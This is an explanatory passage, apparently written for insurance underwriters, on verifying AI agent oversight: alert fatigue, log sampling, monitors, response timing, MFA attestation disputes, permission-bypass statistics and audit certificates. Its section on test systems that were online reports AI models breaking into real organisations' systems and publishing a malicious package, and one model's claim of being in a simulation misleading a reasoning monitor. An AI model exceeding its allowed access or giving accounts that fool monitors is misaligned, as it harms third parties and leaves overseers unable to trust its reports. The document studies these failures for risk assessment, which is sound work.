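In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured the load on the security team at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. One monitoring tool raised about 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, or 24,000 to 134,000 a day, for a team of nine. At 30 seconds per alert, reviewing every alert would take 25 people working eight-hour days at the low end of that range and about 140 at the high end.

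Only about 0.01 percent of the alerts were related to a successful attack. Another 49 percent correctly identified something with a legitimate explanation, such as an outdated program the centre kept on purpose, and at least 27 percent came from failed attacks.

The share of dangerous requests in the retailer's approval queue is also one in 10,000, but the centre's analysts could get many chances to notice a single attack. An attack in November 2021 set off about 1,100 alerts, while one bad refund may leave only one entry. Over 20 years, the team caught about two-thirds of 227 successful attacks on the day they happened. Since 2020, software has also blocked the source of some alerts without waiting for a person.

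Four of the 11 successful attacks during the four years of alert data could not have been detected from the network alerts, even by a team that read every alert. Investigating an attack took 53 days on average, so a company that deletes its logs after a month could lose evidence before the investigation ends. The centre's network is unusually open to outsiders, which probably raises its alert count, and these figures may not apply to a retailer. The team had a SOC 2 type 2 certification, which is supposed to cover operating effectiveness.

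Reading 20,000 actions at 30 seconds each would take the retailer about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour days. At $40 an hour, that would cost about $1.7 million a year, which is more than the $1 million the retailer expects to lose from dangerous requests. It therefore has to read a sample or let software do most of the reading, and the underwriter has to examine whichever method it uses.

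### Checking a sampling rule

Suppose an employee spends three hours and 20 minutes a day reading a random 2 percent of the log, or 400 actions. This is a good way to find common mistakes. If the agent misapplies the returns policy in one in 100 actions, the sample will contain about four examples a day.

A single harmful action, however, has only a 2 percent chance of being in the sample. A fraud made up of 400 small refunds would almost certainly appear, with about eight of them in the sample, but each would look ordinary. The reader would do better with the full recent history of 80 customers than with 400 unrelated entries, because an address change followed by a new card and a refund is suspicious only as a sequence.

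The retailer is more likely to catch harmful actions if it reads every log entry for certain kinds of action, such as refunds to recently changed cards, and a smaller random sample of the rest. The random sample can reveal kinds of harmful action that the retailer didn't think to list. Neither the staff nor the agent should be able to predict which entries it will include.

An underwriter should also check that the sample comes from a complete log. The payment company keeps its own record of refunds, so the retailer can compare that record's total for a given day with the log's. If the payment company shows 1,900 refunds and the log shows 1,750, no sample of the log could include the other 150. The timing of the review also matters, because reading a sample on Friday can't limit a ten-hour loss that happened on Tuesday.

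### Checking an automated monitor

Software can read all 20,000 actions, but somebody has to judge the alerts it produces. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of the retailer's five dangerous requests a year and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless actions. Each year it would raise about 50,000 false alerts, or 200 a day, and four or five real ones. The employee who reads them would in effect be doing the approver's job, with the same reasons to stop looking.

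When real attacks are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Stefan Axelsson described this effect in computer security more than two decades ago, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still calls it a main cause of alert fatigue. For the retailer to get only ten false alerts a day, the monitor could flag at most 0.05 percent of harmless actions. An underwriter should therefore ask for the number of alerts per reader per day as well as the monitor's detection rate.

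Putting the alerts in a better order helps. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested ways of ranking alerts on eight datasets, most of them from simulated networks with staged attacks. They scored each ranking by how often it placed a randomly chosen real alert above a randomly chosen false one, so a random order scores 0.5. Ranking by each detection rule's severity label scored 0.72 on average. Combining severity with how many alerts hit the same machine or user, how varied and rare those alerts were, and whether they came at irregular times scored 0.92.

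With those scores, a real alert in a queue with 200 false ones would rank about 57th on average when sorted by severity and about 17th when sorted by the combined method. An employee with time to check 50 alerts would usually reach the real one only with the combined method. The method should suit AI agents fairly well, since three different warnings about one customer account within an hour deserve more attention than three about unrelated accounts. It would be less effective against a fraudster who copies the size and timing of ordinary refunds.

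The rules behind the alerts also need checking. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that broad detection rules, which security teams believe catch more attacks, significantly increase their workload. Rules that raise the same alert repeatedly or don't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones have the same effect. The retailer's monitor, for example, should separate refunds that went through from those the payment company refused.

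Staff often add exceptions to a noisy rule. This can be sensible, but *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exceptions accumulate and persist. If the retailer set its monitor to ignore a warehouse account during a product recall in May, that account might still be unmonitored in December. An underwriter should ask for the list of exceptions, with the owner, reason and end date of each.

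Who reads the alerts also matters. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) summarises an experiment in which knowing the particular network improved people's decisions more than general security expertise did. An experienced refunds clerk may therefore review the retailer's alerts better than an outside security service that has never handled a return.

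### Timing the response

An underwriter can test the whole chain, from the log entry to the person who stops the agent, with a short procedure.

1. Ask who read yesterday's alerts. The answer should be a person's name, with a deputy for nights and holidays. Access records can confirm that this person opened the alerts.
2. Plant a harmless event, with the same permission and safeguards as for a planted request. An invented customer could change their email address, delivery address and card within ten minutes and then receive a $4,000 refund to an account that the retailer owns.
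3. Record when the alert appears, when somebody opens it and when somebody stops the agent or reverses the refund. Repeat the test at a quiet hour.
4. With management's agreement, cut off the monitor's supply of data for an hour and see whether anyone notices. Equifax would have failed this test for many months.
5. Trace ten past alerts to a decision. Pick them at random from the monitor's own records, since the retailer would naturally offer its best examples. For each one, find out who opened it, what they decided and why.
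6. Ask what has changed because of log review. Good answers include a new refund limit, a corrected instruction to the agent or a rewritten rule, each with a date and the log entry that prompted it.

The results might look like this for the fraud that costs $20,000 an hour, if the agent also works at weekends.

| | Tuesday, 2 p.m. | Saturday, 8 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Alert appears | After 2 minutes | After 2 minutes |
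| Somebody opens it | After 1 hour 10 minutes | After 37 hours, on Monday morning |
| Somebody stops the agent | After 1 hour 30 minutes | After 37 hours 30 minutes |
| Loss | $30,000 | $200,000 |

The monitor performed equally well both times, so the retailer could truthfully report that it detects suspicious refunds within two minutes. But the loss depends on when somebody stops the agent, and a fraudster who knows the office hours will act on Saturday. An underwriter who considered only the Tuesday result would overestimate how much the monitor reduces losses.

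The retailer could protect itself on weekends without hiring anyone by having software pause refunds automatically once they exceed $10,000 in an hour. At this fraud's pace, refunds would pause after 30 minutes on either day. Target had a similar option in FireEye's automatic deletion but didn't use it. Automatic pauses can delay refunds to honest customers during a busy sale, so the underwriter should check that nobody has raised the limit or switched the pause off.

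Checking ten past alerts is enough to expose widespread neglect. If 30 percent of alerts never got a decision, all ten would have one only about 3 percent of the time. If 10 percent never got one, all ten would have one about 35 percent of the time, so the check can easily miss an occasional lapse. A recorded decision also doesn't always mean someone read the alert. If one person closed forty alerts in the same minute with the note "reviewed", those alerts should count as unread.

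It is a warning sign if log review has led to no changes in a year, although a simple and stable agent might need few changes. Real incidents provide further evidence. AIUC suggests that companies record how they detected each incident, how long detection took and which control limited the loss. An underwriter can compare those times with the results of the planted events, which may be better than usual if the staff suspected a test. The whole procedure would probably take a tester two or three days, mostly spent preparing the planted events.

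### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, providers of these systems must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for companies that use the systems.

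The amending law that the European Union published in July 2026 postponed all three articles without changing their wording. They now apply from the same dates as the rules on human oversight, which are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A system already on the market by its date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The European Commission may also limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 for some AI inside products where product-safety law already gives equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones.

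No article of the Act requires a person to read the logs. Article 26 requires companies that use high-risk systems to monitor them according to the provider's instructions, and Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale. The Commission must publish guidance on Article 72 monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. A company that ignored its logs might struggle to show that it monitored anything, but it could point to customer complaints or monthly statistics instead. An underwriter therefore can't tell how quickly an applicant would respond to a problem from its statement that it "meets the Act's logging requirements".

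Six months is also short for insurance. Suppose an engineer changes the agent's refund rules in March and nobody notices the resulting loss until October. A company that kept logs only for the legal minimum would have deleted the March entries in September. The Act probably doesn't cover the retailer's refund agent, so the insurer has to set the retention period in the policy. A sensible minimum is the policy year plus the time allowed for reporting a claim, with customers' personal details removed where data protection law requires it.

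## Comparing signed answers with the running system

Underwriters can't run a planted test on every answer in an application. They accept most answers, such as which refunds need approval and which systems the agent can reach, on a company officer's signature. Even an honest officer's answer can be wrong. The question may be vague, the officer may rely on a colleague's summary, or an engineer may change the setting a month later. Two disputes over multi-factor authentication (MFA) show what a wrong answer can cost once the company files a claim.

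### Travelers and International Control Services

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, with 150 employees, applied to Travelers for cyber insurance in March 2022. The application asked whether ICS "requires multi-factor authentication for administrative or privileged access", and ICS answered yes. It also answered yes on a separate multi-factor authentication (MFA) attestation, which asked about all internal and remote administrator access to its servers and other machines. According to the law firm Reed Smith, Travelers alleged that ICS had also claimed to require MFA for email, remote access and network equipment.

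Travelers issued a $1 million policy that started on 4 April. In May, attackers installed ransomware on ICS's servers. After investigating, Travelers alleged that ICS had used MFA only on its firewall, the barrier between its network and the internet, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). On 6 July, Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, saying it would never have issued it if it had known this.

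The two companies settled before the court decided who was right. According to Insurance Journal, they filed an agreement on 26 August to treat the policy as void from the start, with no cover for any past, present or future claim and each side paying its own costs. ICS therefore lost its cover for all cyber losses, including those unrelated to MFA.

*Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, an analysis by another law firm, Taft, argues that Travelers might have had trouble winning. The application question never mentions servers. The attestation does, but Taft suggests that a password plus a security badge for the server room could count as MFA. That argument looks strained, because Travelers was plainly worried about attackers who never enter the building. Taft argues more plausibly that if administrators working from home had to pass MFA to reach the network, an executive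 could honestly believe that remote access to the servers required it.

ICS's representative also certified both forms only to the best of their knowledge and belief. Illinois law normally lets an insurer void a policy over a false answer that materially affected its decision, even if the applicant didn't mean to deceive. Taft explains that, because of the reference to belief, Travelers would have had to prove that the signatory knew the answers were false. An underwriter who accepts such wording gets a statement of what one person believes, and gives that person a reason not to look too closely at the system before signing.

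Bortnick and Meer warn in *Practical Implications of Travelers v. ICS* that the average chief executive may not fully understand the technical questions on these forms. They report growing agreement that a company's technology or security chief should answer them. This should help, but it isn't enough on its own, because Travelers said that a person responsible for ICS's network security had signed the application alongside the chief executive.

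Travelers also had a specific reason to check, because ICS had told it about an earlier ransomware attack, in December 2020, in which hackers used an administrator's username and password. MFA is a standard defence against stolen passwords, and ICS said it had improved its security since the attack. Travelers accepted the signed forms in March and by early July had worked out where ICS used MFA and where it didn't. A list of ICS's login settings would probably have given Travelers the same information before it issued the policy.

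### Hamilton's unfinished rollout

On 25 February 2024, ransomware disabled about 80 percent of the city of Hamilton, Ontario's network. According to the professional association ISACA, the attackers got in through an exposed system with weak credentials. They demanded about C$18.5 million. The city refused to pay and recovered most of its systems from backups.

By 30 June 2025 the recovery had cost C$18.3 million, of which more than C$14 million went to outside experts, according to a staff report described by CP24. The insurer refused to pay a claim of C$5 million, according to Assured's *Cyber Intelligence Briefing* (2025). Hamilton would still have had to pay the other C$13.3 million if the insurer had accepted the claim, although some headlines linked the refusal to the full C$18.3 million.

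The policy excluded any loss whose root cause was a lack of MFA. Hamilton started introducing MFA in January 2024, and only some parts of the city government had it at the time of the attack, according to CHCH's *Councillors seek answers after Hamilton denied insurance claim for 2024 cyberattack*. The lawyers the city hired to review the refusal agreed with the insurer, and the city decided not to sue, according to the Hamilton Independent, which cited the city's own report.

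The insurer in this case relied on the policy's terms and did not accuse the city of giving a false answer. But there was a similar gap between the security on paper and the security in use, and people on both sides had reason to know about it. The insurer had asked for MFA in late 2022. Brad Clark, a city councillor, said the city had known in 2023 that it didn't meet the requirement and that staff hadn't told the council, according to Global News' *Ontario city facing full $18.3M cyberattack bill after insurer denies claim* (2025).

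Clark asked several times who was responsible for complying with the policy. The acting chief information officer pointed to previous leadership, and the city manager said that no individual had decided against introducing MFA earlier. In October 2025, Hamilton's auditor general reported that the city had not completed most recommendations from a 2021 security audit by the time of the attack. The auditor general attributed this to too few staff, frequent changes of leadership and fragmented practices, according to the Hamilton Independent.

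If the insurer had asked every few months how many systems had MFA, the answers would have shown that the rollout made no progress in 2023. The insurer also needed a list of the systems without MFA and the name of the person responsible for finishing the rollout, because a city with MFA on 95 percent of its systems can still have its whole network compromised through one exposed server.

### When nobody approves the command

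Two employees can run the same AI agent with different settings, and either can change theirs mid-task. Suppose the retailer also has 20 developers who use Claude Code, the coding agent from the experiment on approvals, and it attests that "a person approves each command". Figures that Anthropic published for June 2026 suggest that this would often be false, because a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks entirely.

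Many other users had given the agent standing permissions. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5 percent had a rule letting it run certain shell commands (instructions to the computer's operating system) without asking. A rule that covers only one safe command can be harmless, but 5 percent allowed any shell command. Another 43 percent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same because such a program can do almost anything a shell command can. The share of users with a rule was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks.

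Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5 and 43 percent are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. About 48 percent of users had given a very broad permission in the first case, and about 24 percent in the second. Even at 24 percent, there would be a more than 99 percent chance that at least one developer in a company with 20 typical developers had done so, assuming that they chose independently and that the company had no central settings.

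These figures don't measure how much danger the users were in. Some of the sessions without checks may have run on sealed machines where the agent could do little damage. Anthropic also reports that 62 percent of users had bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, but that includes people who did so only once. A particular applicant may not resemble the average user, but an underwriter still has reason to verify a "yes" to a question about "each command."

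Approval fatigue explains some of these exceptions. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto switched to automated checks because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permissions entirely. An insurer that requires approval for every command may therefore get fewer approvals than one that requires it only for a few important commands.

An attestation can also become false without anyone at the company changing anything. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made its automated classifier the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. If a team had never chosen a default, a statement about human approval that was true when signed on 1 August could have been false two weeks later. Administrators can prevent this by setting a default for the whole organisation, which Anthropic's change did not override. But a default only determines how a session starts, and users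 can normally switch modes with a keystroke. The underwriter should therefore ask what users can change as well as what the company has chosen.

That change probably made the team safer, since the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's experiment. An underwriter who finds a mismatch between the form and the system knows that the file is wrong, but not whether the risk has gone up or down. To learn that, the underwriter has to find out what replaced the control.

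### Test systems that were online

Anthropic was wrong about the settings of some systems it used to test its models' hacking skills. In each exercise, a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret information. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the connection was open, and they broke into the systems of real organisations. In one exercise, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems downloaded and ran.

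Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the tests. Neither company knew about it until July 2026, when a similar incident at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. If an underwriter had asked either company in June whether these tests ran in isolation, an honest officer would have signed "yes".

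The review was incomplete too. Anthropic reported in September that it had missed a set of runs that also had internet access, including a fourth break-in from January. It found them in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. A company can check every system on its list and still give a false answer if the list is incomplete.

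Anthropic writes that it could have found the problem sooner by checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it admits it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test system. It now asks outside testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real runs begin. It also examined its internal tests and found other configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere.

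The agent's own account in the records could also mislead readers. One model kept writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later ran an automated monitor over that model's written reasoning, the monitor treated this as true and missed the incident. A record of network connections would have been better evidence of whether the system was online.

Hinton (2026), in *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away*, links the incidents to Erin Kenneally's 2025 question about whether an AI company's network security policy would cover customers' lawsuits over an agent's unauthorised access. Whatever the policy's wording, an insurer facing such a claim would want to know what the company had said about isolation and whether anyone had tried to open a web page from inside the test system, a check that takes about a minute.

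### Asking how much instead of whether

An application might contain this question:

> Does a person approve all high-risk actions taken by AI agents? (Yes/No)

The retailer could reasonably answer yes while it lets most refunds through, because the question doesn't define "high-risk". A person who glances at a list of completed refunds on Friday might count as approving them. A company with three agents and three different rules has to squeeze them into one answer, and nothing in the question indicates whether the answer describes today, last year or the company's intentions. A better version asks for numbers, exceptions and a source:

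> For each AI agent that can move money, change customer records or run commands, please answer these questions for the last full calendar month.
>
> 1. How many actions of each kind did the agent take, and how many did a person approve before they took effect?
> 2. What rule decides which actions need approval, and when did somebody last change it?
> 3. Which users, hours, accounts or modes are exempt from the rule, and who agreed to each exemption?
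> 4. Which system did these figures come from, and who extracted them?

A figure of "98 percent approved" means little if the retailer left an agent out of the total, so the total should come from a source outside the team that runs the control. The payment company has a count of the refunds that went out, and the AI provider's bill lists the accounts that used its models, including any that the compliance office doesn't know about.

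The longer question takes more work to answer, and a small company may not keep the figures. In that case, the insurer should accept "we don't know" as an answer but give no credit for the control. It should also accept imperfect numbers, because applicants will learn to report 100 percent if it turns away everyone who reports less.

Questions also need regular revision. Insurance Business' *Cyberattack tactics are outpacing what renewal forms ask* (2026) warns that a change in how ransomware gets in has put at risk the cover clients think they have. An underwriter of AI agents who asks only about human approval will soon miss the most important control at companies that have moved to automated checks.

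### Checking the answers

The retailer attested in January that a person approves every refund above $500. In June, the underwriter wants to know whether that is still true.

The underwriter begins with the settings, watching on a shared screen as an engineer at the retailer exports the approval rule and its change history from the live software. A screenshot or typed summary is weaker evidence because it may be old or come from a test copy. For a coding agent, the underwriter needs the company-wide settings, each user's own rules, and the mode in which sessions ran. Claude Code, for example, ignores very broad standing permissions while its classifier is on but leaves them in the settings file, and they take effect again when the user switches modes. Someone who read only the file could think a dangerous permission was active when it wasn't, or dismiss one that could become active again.

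Next, the underwriter compares the exported rule with telemetry and with records that the retailer doesn't control.

| Evidence | Refunds above $500 |
|---|---|
| Attestation, signed in January | A person approves every one |
| Approval rule, exported in June | A person approves those above $5,000; an engineer changed the amount on 14 March |
| Payment company's records for May | 1,200 refunds, 75 of them above $5,000 |
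| Approval records for May | A person approved 60 before payment |

In May, only 60 of the 1,200 refunds, or 5 percent, were actually approved. The new threshold accounts for 1,125 of the missing approvals, but the other 15 refunds were above $5,000 and needed approval even under the new rule. The exported settings alone would not have revealed them. The underwriter opens those 15 cases and finds that they all happened at weekends, when the software releases a waiting refund after two hours if nobody responds. An engineer added that feature so that customers wouldn't have to wait until Monday, and nobody told the person who signed the form.

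Complete counts like these are possible for refunds because the payment company lists every one. For a coding agent, the underwriter may have to read a random sample of sessions instead. If a quarter of the retailer's sessions bypassed the checks, as in Anthropic's figures, a sample of 10 would have about a 94 percent chance of including at least one of them. Showing that exceptions are rare takes far more sessions. At 95 percent confidence, 59 sessions without an exception support a rate below 5 percent, and 299 support a rate below 1 percent. The sample should include sessions from many developers, because the underwriter can't judge the other 17 from 59 sessions by three careful people.

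Reading the sessions also reveals problems that a count would not show. An approval might come a minute after the command has run, or from a shared account that a script uses to approve everything. If the company uses automated checks, the underwriter should also look for blocked actions. Gusto's classifier blocked something in about 10 percent of sessions, so a similar company with no blocks in a month may have switched its classifier off.

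The underwriter then asks the retailer to list its exceptions, such as emergency access, test accounts and agents that one department bought for itself, and compares the list with the records. A listed exception with a reason and an end date is usually a manageable risk, but if the records show one that the retailer didn't know about, like the weekend release, the underwriter has reason to doubt the retailer's other answers.

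These differences can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a planted test in February found that the approver caught 90 percent of dangerous requests, so the insurer would expect to lose about $83,000 a year. Suppose also that two of the year's five dangerous requests are refunds between $500 and $5,000, which no longer reach the approver after March. The overall catch rate then falls to 54 percent, and the insurer's expected losses rise to about $383,000 at an annual rate, although the approver is as careful as before.

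The retailer should therefore repeat the comparison after any change that could affect the answer, such as a new threshold, a new tool for the agent, a new model or a new default from the supplier. Software can compare the live threshold with the attested $500 every day and notify the retailer's compliance office when they differ. The full check would probably take a specialist about three days the first time, or about $3,600 at $150 an hour, and less after that because the exports and comparisons would already be set up. That expense is easy to justify for the retailer's policy, but not for a small firm whose agent only drafts emails.

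### What an outside scan can find

Some cyber insurers already run external scans, which look for servers, login pages and outdated software that anyone on the internet can reach. Bortnick and Meer recommend such scans and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in with the company's permission. Scans are cheap, and an insurer can repeat them daily.

A scan can also wrongly suggest that a system is secure. If Travelers' account is right, ICS used MFA only on its firewall. A scan from outside the network would have found MFA there and might have supported the answer on the form. In Hamilton, a scan could probably have found the exposed server, but not its weak credentials unless the scanner tried to log in, which requires the city's permission. In Anthropic's tests, the problem was an open route out of the system. Scanners look for routes in, so only a test from inside would reliably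 have found it.

Most of what matters about an agent is equally hard to see from outside, including its approval threshold, its users' standing permissions and its weekend exceptions. But anyone who talks to a customer-facing agent can learn something about it. With management's agreement, a tester could buy a $600 chair from the retailer, return it and ask the agent for a refund. If the agent issues the refund in four seconds, no person reviewed it, and the January attestation is wrong. A refund that takes ten minutes doesn't prove that a person reviewed it, since the payment company may have caused the delay.

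Scans are most useful for checking whether the company's list of its systems is complete. If the insurer finds a server or chatbot that isn't in the application, the signatory evidently didn't know about all of the company's systems, and the underwriter should check the rest of the form more closely.

### Objections to sharing telemetry

The retailer may not want to send its insurer a stream of data from the agent. Refund records contain customers' names, addresses and purchases, and a coding agent's sessions can include passwords and secret source code. The data also describes employees. Because the retailer has only one approver, a monthly "average decision time" shows how quickly that person works. Some European countries require employers to inform or consult staff before monitoring them.

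The retailer could avoid much of this privacy problem by sending summary figures instead of records. A monthly report could give the current approval threshold, the date it last changed, the number of refunds above $500, the number that a person approved, and the share of coding sessions in each permission mode. None of these figures identifies a customer or measures how fast the approver works. The insurer can't verify them without seeing some of the underlying records, but an independent assessor could check those records and report only the result. Anthropic's agreement with METR works partly in this way. For an initial eight weeks, METR gets wide access to records, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Such a review costs more than a data feed, and the insurer has to trust the assessor not to fabricate evidence.

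The retailer's lawyers may also object because, if the agent harms customers and they sue, the customers' lawyers could request the telemetry, just as they could request a measured catch rate. It might show that the retailer knew in April that nobody was approving most refunds and did nothing until October. This risk is real but smaller than it first appears, because the customers' lawyers could already request the payment records and the history of settings changes, and the telemetry would add only evidence that the retailer knew about the missing approvals.

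The retailer may also fear that the insurer will search the data for an excuse to refuse a claim. Some lapses are brief and harmless, such as an hour without approvals during a software update, and a retailer that expects to be punished for each one has reason to share as little data as possible. The insurer can reduce this fear by agreeing in writing which figures it will receive, what it may use them for, and how long the retailer has to fix a problem after reporting it.

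Insurers have their own reason to hesitate over monthly reports. In many US states, an insurer that learns an answer was false and keeps collecting premiums can lose the right to rescind the policy. If the retailer's April report lists a threshold of $5,000 and the insurer files it unread, a court might later decide that the insurer knew the signed answer was false. An insurer should therefore ask only for figures that a named employee will compare with the signed answers each month.

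## Judging a certificate and the auditor behind it

The full check of the retailer's refund approvals takes a specialist about three days, and an underwriter with 40 applications waiting would rather read a certificate. A certificate is a third party's statement that a firm or product meets a published standard. It can replace the full check if the auditor did similar work on the same agent. Many auditors will have done something else, such as reviewing the policies of the company that built the agent, and the underwriter can find out what they did only by reading the report behind the certificate.

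### What an audit report covers

Suppose the retailer sends a SOC 2 type 2 report, which covers how controls operated as well as how they were designed. The retailer chose which systems the accountant would examine. If the report describes the website and the customer database but not the refund agent, it provides no evidence about the agent, even if the accountant's opinion is clean.

Reports can also leave out suppliers, and they often list controls that customers must run themselves. If the retailer rents its agent from a software vendor, the vendor's report might state that each customer sets its own limit for refund approvals. The vendor's auditor would not have checked the limit the retailer chose.

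An audit report may be out of date by the time an underwriter reads it. A report covering January to June may come out in August and reach the underwriter in December. Companies often cover the months since June with a "bridge letter", in which their own managers state that nothing important has changed. No auditor has checked that letter, so it deserves no more trust than any other self-attestation.

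A type 2 report is only as reliable as the auditor's tests. In May, a person approved only 60 of the retailer's 1,200 refunds above $500. Two auditors could each truthfully report testing a sample of 25 and get very different results. One who sampled the approval records would find a person's approval on every entry, because those records contain only approvals. One who sampled these refunds from the payment company's list would find about 24 without any approval.

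Even the better sample would not measure the catch rate. Auditors usually test whether an authorised person performed a step each time the procedure required it, so an approver who approves 200 requests a day without reading them would pass.

### The ability to intervene

HITRUST, which certifies information security, includes a requirement with the same weakness in its AI security assessments. It requires that the design of an AI application "allows its human operators the ability" to evaluate the model's outputs before relying on them, and to intervene in actions the model starts, such as sending emails or changing records.

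Assessors check whether the company has a policy and a procedure for this requirement, either of which can be undocumented, and whether it has implemented the requirement, measures it and manages the problems it finds. The suggested test of implementation is to review the application and confirm that it lets people evaluate and intervene. The retailer's approval screen would pass this test on its first day, and would still pass if the approver never refused anything.

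The measurement step comes closer to what an underwriter needs. It mentions reviews, tests or audits of how effective the control is, although its example again measures whether the application allows people to intervene. A demanding assessor could ask for a catch rate, but the step also leaves room for a hurried one to accept a monthly confirmation that the "refuse" button works.

The requirement is still useful because people can't intervene in a system that gives them no way to do so. To show that people do intervene, the retailer would need a result such as "in the last quarter, approvers refused 22 of 25 dangerous planted requests". An underwriter who receives a HITRUST report should treat the requirement as proof that the screen exists and ask separately for a result like this.

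### What AIUC-1 tests and what it documents

AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, goes further because it requires tests of the agent itself. The July 2026 text accompanies AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board, *Response to Consultation*, and has 51 active requirements on security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society. Under each requirement, the text lists controls that a company should have and others that it may add. The vendor Cabahu counts 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls.

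Six of the requirements call for outside or adversarial testing at least every three months. The tests cover attacks such as prompt injection, as well as harmful outputs, out-of-scope answers, customer-defined risks, invented facts, and tool calls. In the tool-call tests, testers try to make the agent take unauthorised actions or reach restricted data. AIUC gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. Schellman, an audit firm that works with AIUC, says there are thousands of test scenarios.

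A company can meet many of the other requirements mostly with documents, such as data policies, plans for handling failures, a list of where it processes data, and a record of which laws apply. To show that its agent can't help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, it can rely on test results from the developer of the underlying model. This is sensible, since a retailer can't be expected to test a model's knowledge of nerve agents, but the certificate is then based partly on secondhand evidence.

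| Subject | Status in AIUC-1 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the agent's tools, speed and transactions | Should | Settings, plus quarterly tests of tool calls |
| Human approval of sensitive actions | May | An approval workflow, if the company selects this control |
| Flagging risky outputs for a person to review | Optional requirement | Detection rules and alerts |
| A way for users to pause or stop the agent | Optional requirement | A working mechanism |
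| Logs of inputs, steps and outputs | Should | Log records and storage settings |
| Logs of every tool result and approval in a chain of actions | May | More detailed records |
| Logs that nobody can alter unnoticed | May | Technical safeguards on storage |
| Plans for security breaches and harmful outputs | Should | A document with named owners |

An agent can therefore be certified without any human approval step. This is defensible because people caught few dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and fatigue doesn't weaken limits on tools and transactions as it does human review. If these limits blocked 80 percent of the retailer's dangerous requests, its approver would receive one a year instead of five, and expected losses would fall from $1 million to $200,000 even if the approver caught nothing.

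The certificate is much weaker evidence about the approver. If a company chooses human review, an optional control suggests that it track response times and regularly review how well the workflow functions. The text sets no catch rate for the approver, and the quarterly tests target the agent. AIUC recommended a higher standard to the Financial Stability Board, proposing that staff be able to pause an agent and that somebody test whether the intervention works. An underwriter could ask holders of AIUC's certificate for the same test.

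Logging has a similar gap. The standard calls for logs that support investigations, alerts when an agent exceeds its authority, and escalation contacts for suspected attacks. But it sets no deadline for opening an alert, and it makes protecting logs from alteration optional.

### Who audits and who tests

Outside auditors accredited by AIUC assess the controls. AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews both sets of results and issues the certificate. Schellman was the first of these auditors. BSI, the British standards company, now offers the controls audit too, and Sensiba has provisional accreditation. Sensiba writes that auditors must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. That would be a real improvement on reading policies, but Sensiba sells these audits and has a reason to describe them favourably.

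The controls audit happens once a year and the technical tests at least quarterly. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to ask for the most recent retest. An agent can also change a great deal in three months. AIUC lists changes that should prompt a new assessment, including a new model, new instructions, new tools and a different approval threshold. The retailer's engineer changed the approval threshold in March without telling anyone.

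AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that certification "should not be treated as synonymous with assurance", because conforming to a standard is different from having controls that work in a particular setting. It added that a vendor's certificate does not show that a customer has configured the product properly. If the retailer's vendor holds an AIUC-1 certificate, the underwriter has evidence about the product as the vendor set it up, but not about the threshold, the weekend release or the approver, which are up to the retailer.

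Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about earlier certifications, adds that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so a vendor decides what counts as one and which of its agents to submit. AIUC proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, but even with a definition, a vendor with five agents could certify only the safest and advertise the result as if it covered all five.

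### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to companies that hold one. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. SOC 2 and ISO 42001, a standard for how companies manage AI, both have an outside body that governs who may audit. AIUC answers to no such body, although Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that more than 100 security executives contributed to the standard.

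AIUC's roles also overlap before the audit. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's team helps the client fix gaps, including missing policies and technical controls, and then runs the technical tests before the outside auditor comes in. A tester who has just helped repair a control may find it awkward to report that the repair failed. The outside auditor reduces this problem for the controls, but AIUC alone runs the tests that distinguish its certificate from others.

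According to Zeltser, AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would bear the losses on agents it certifies. A certifier that pays claims can lose money if it certifies carelessly, which is a much better reason to take care than a code of ethics. A rating agency in 2007 lost only reputation when a security it had rated highly failed.

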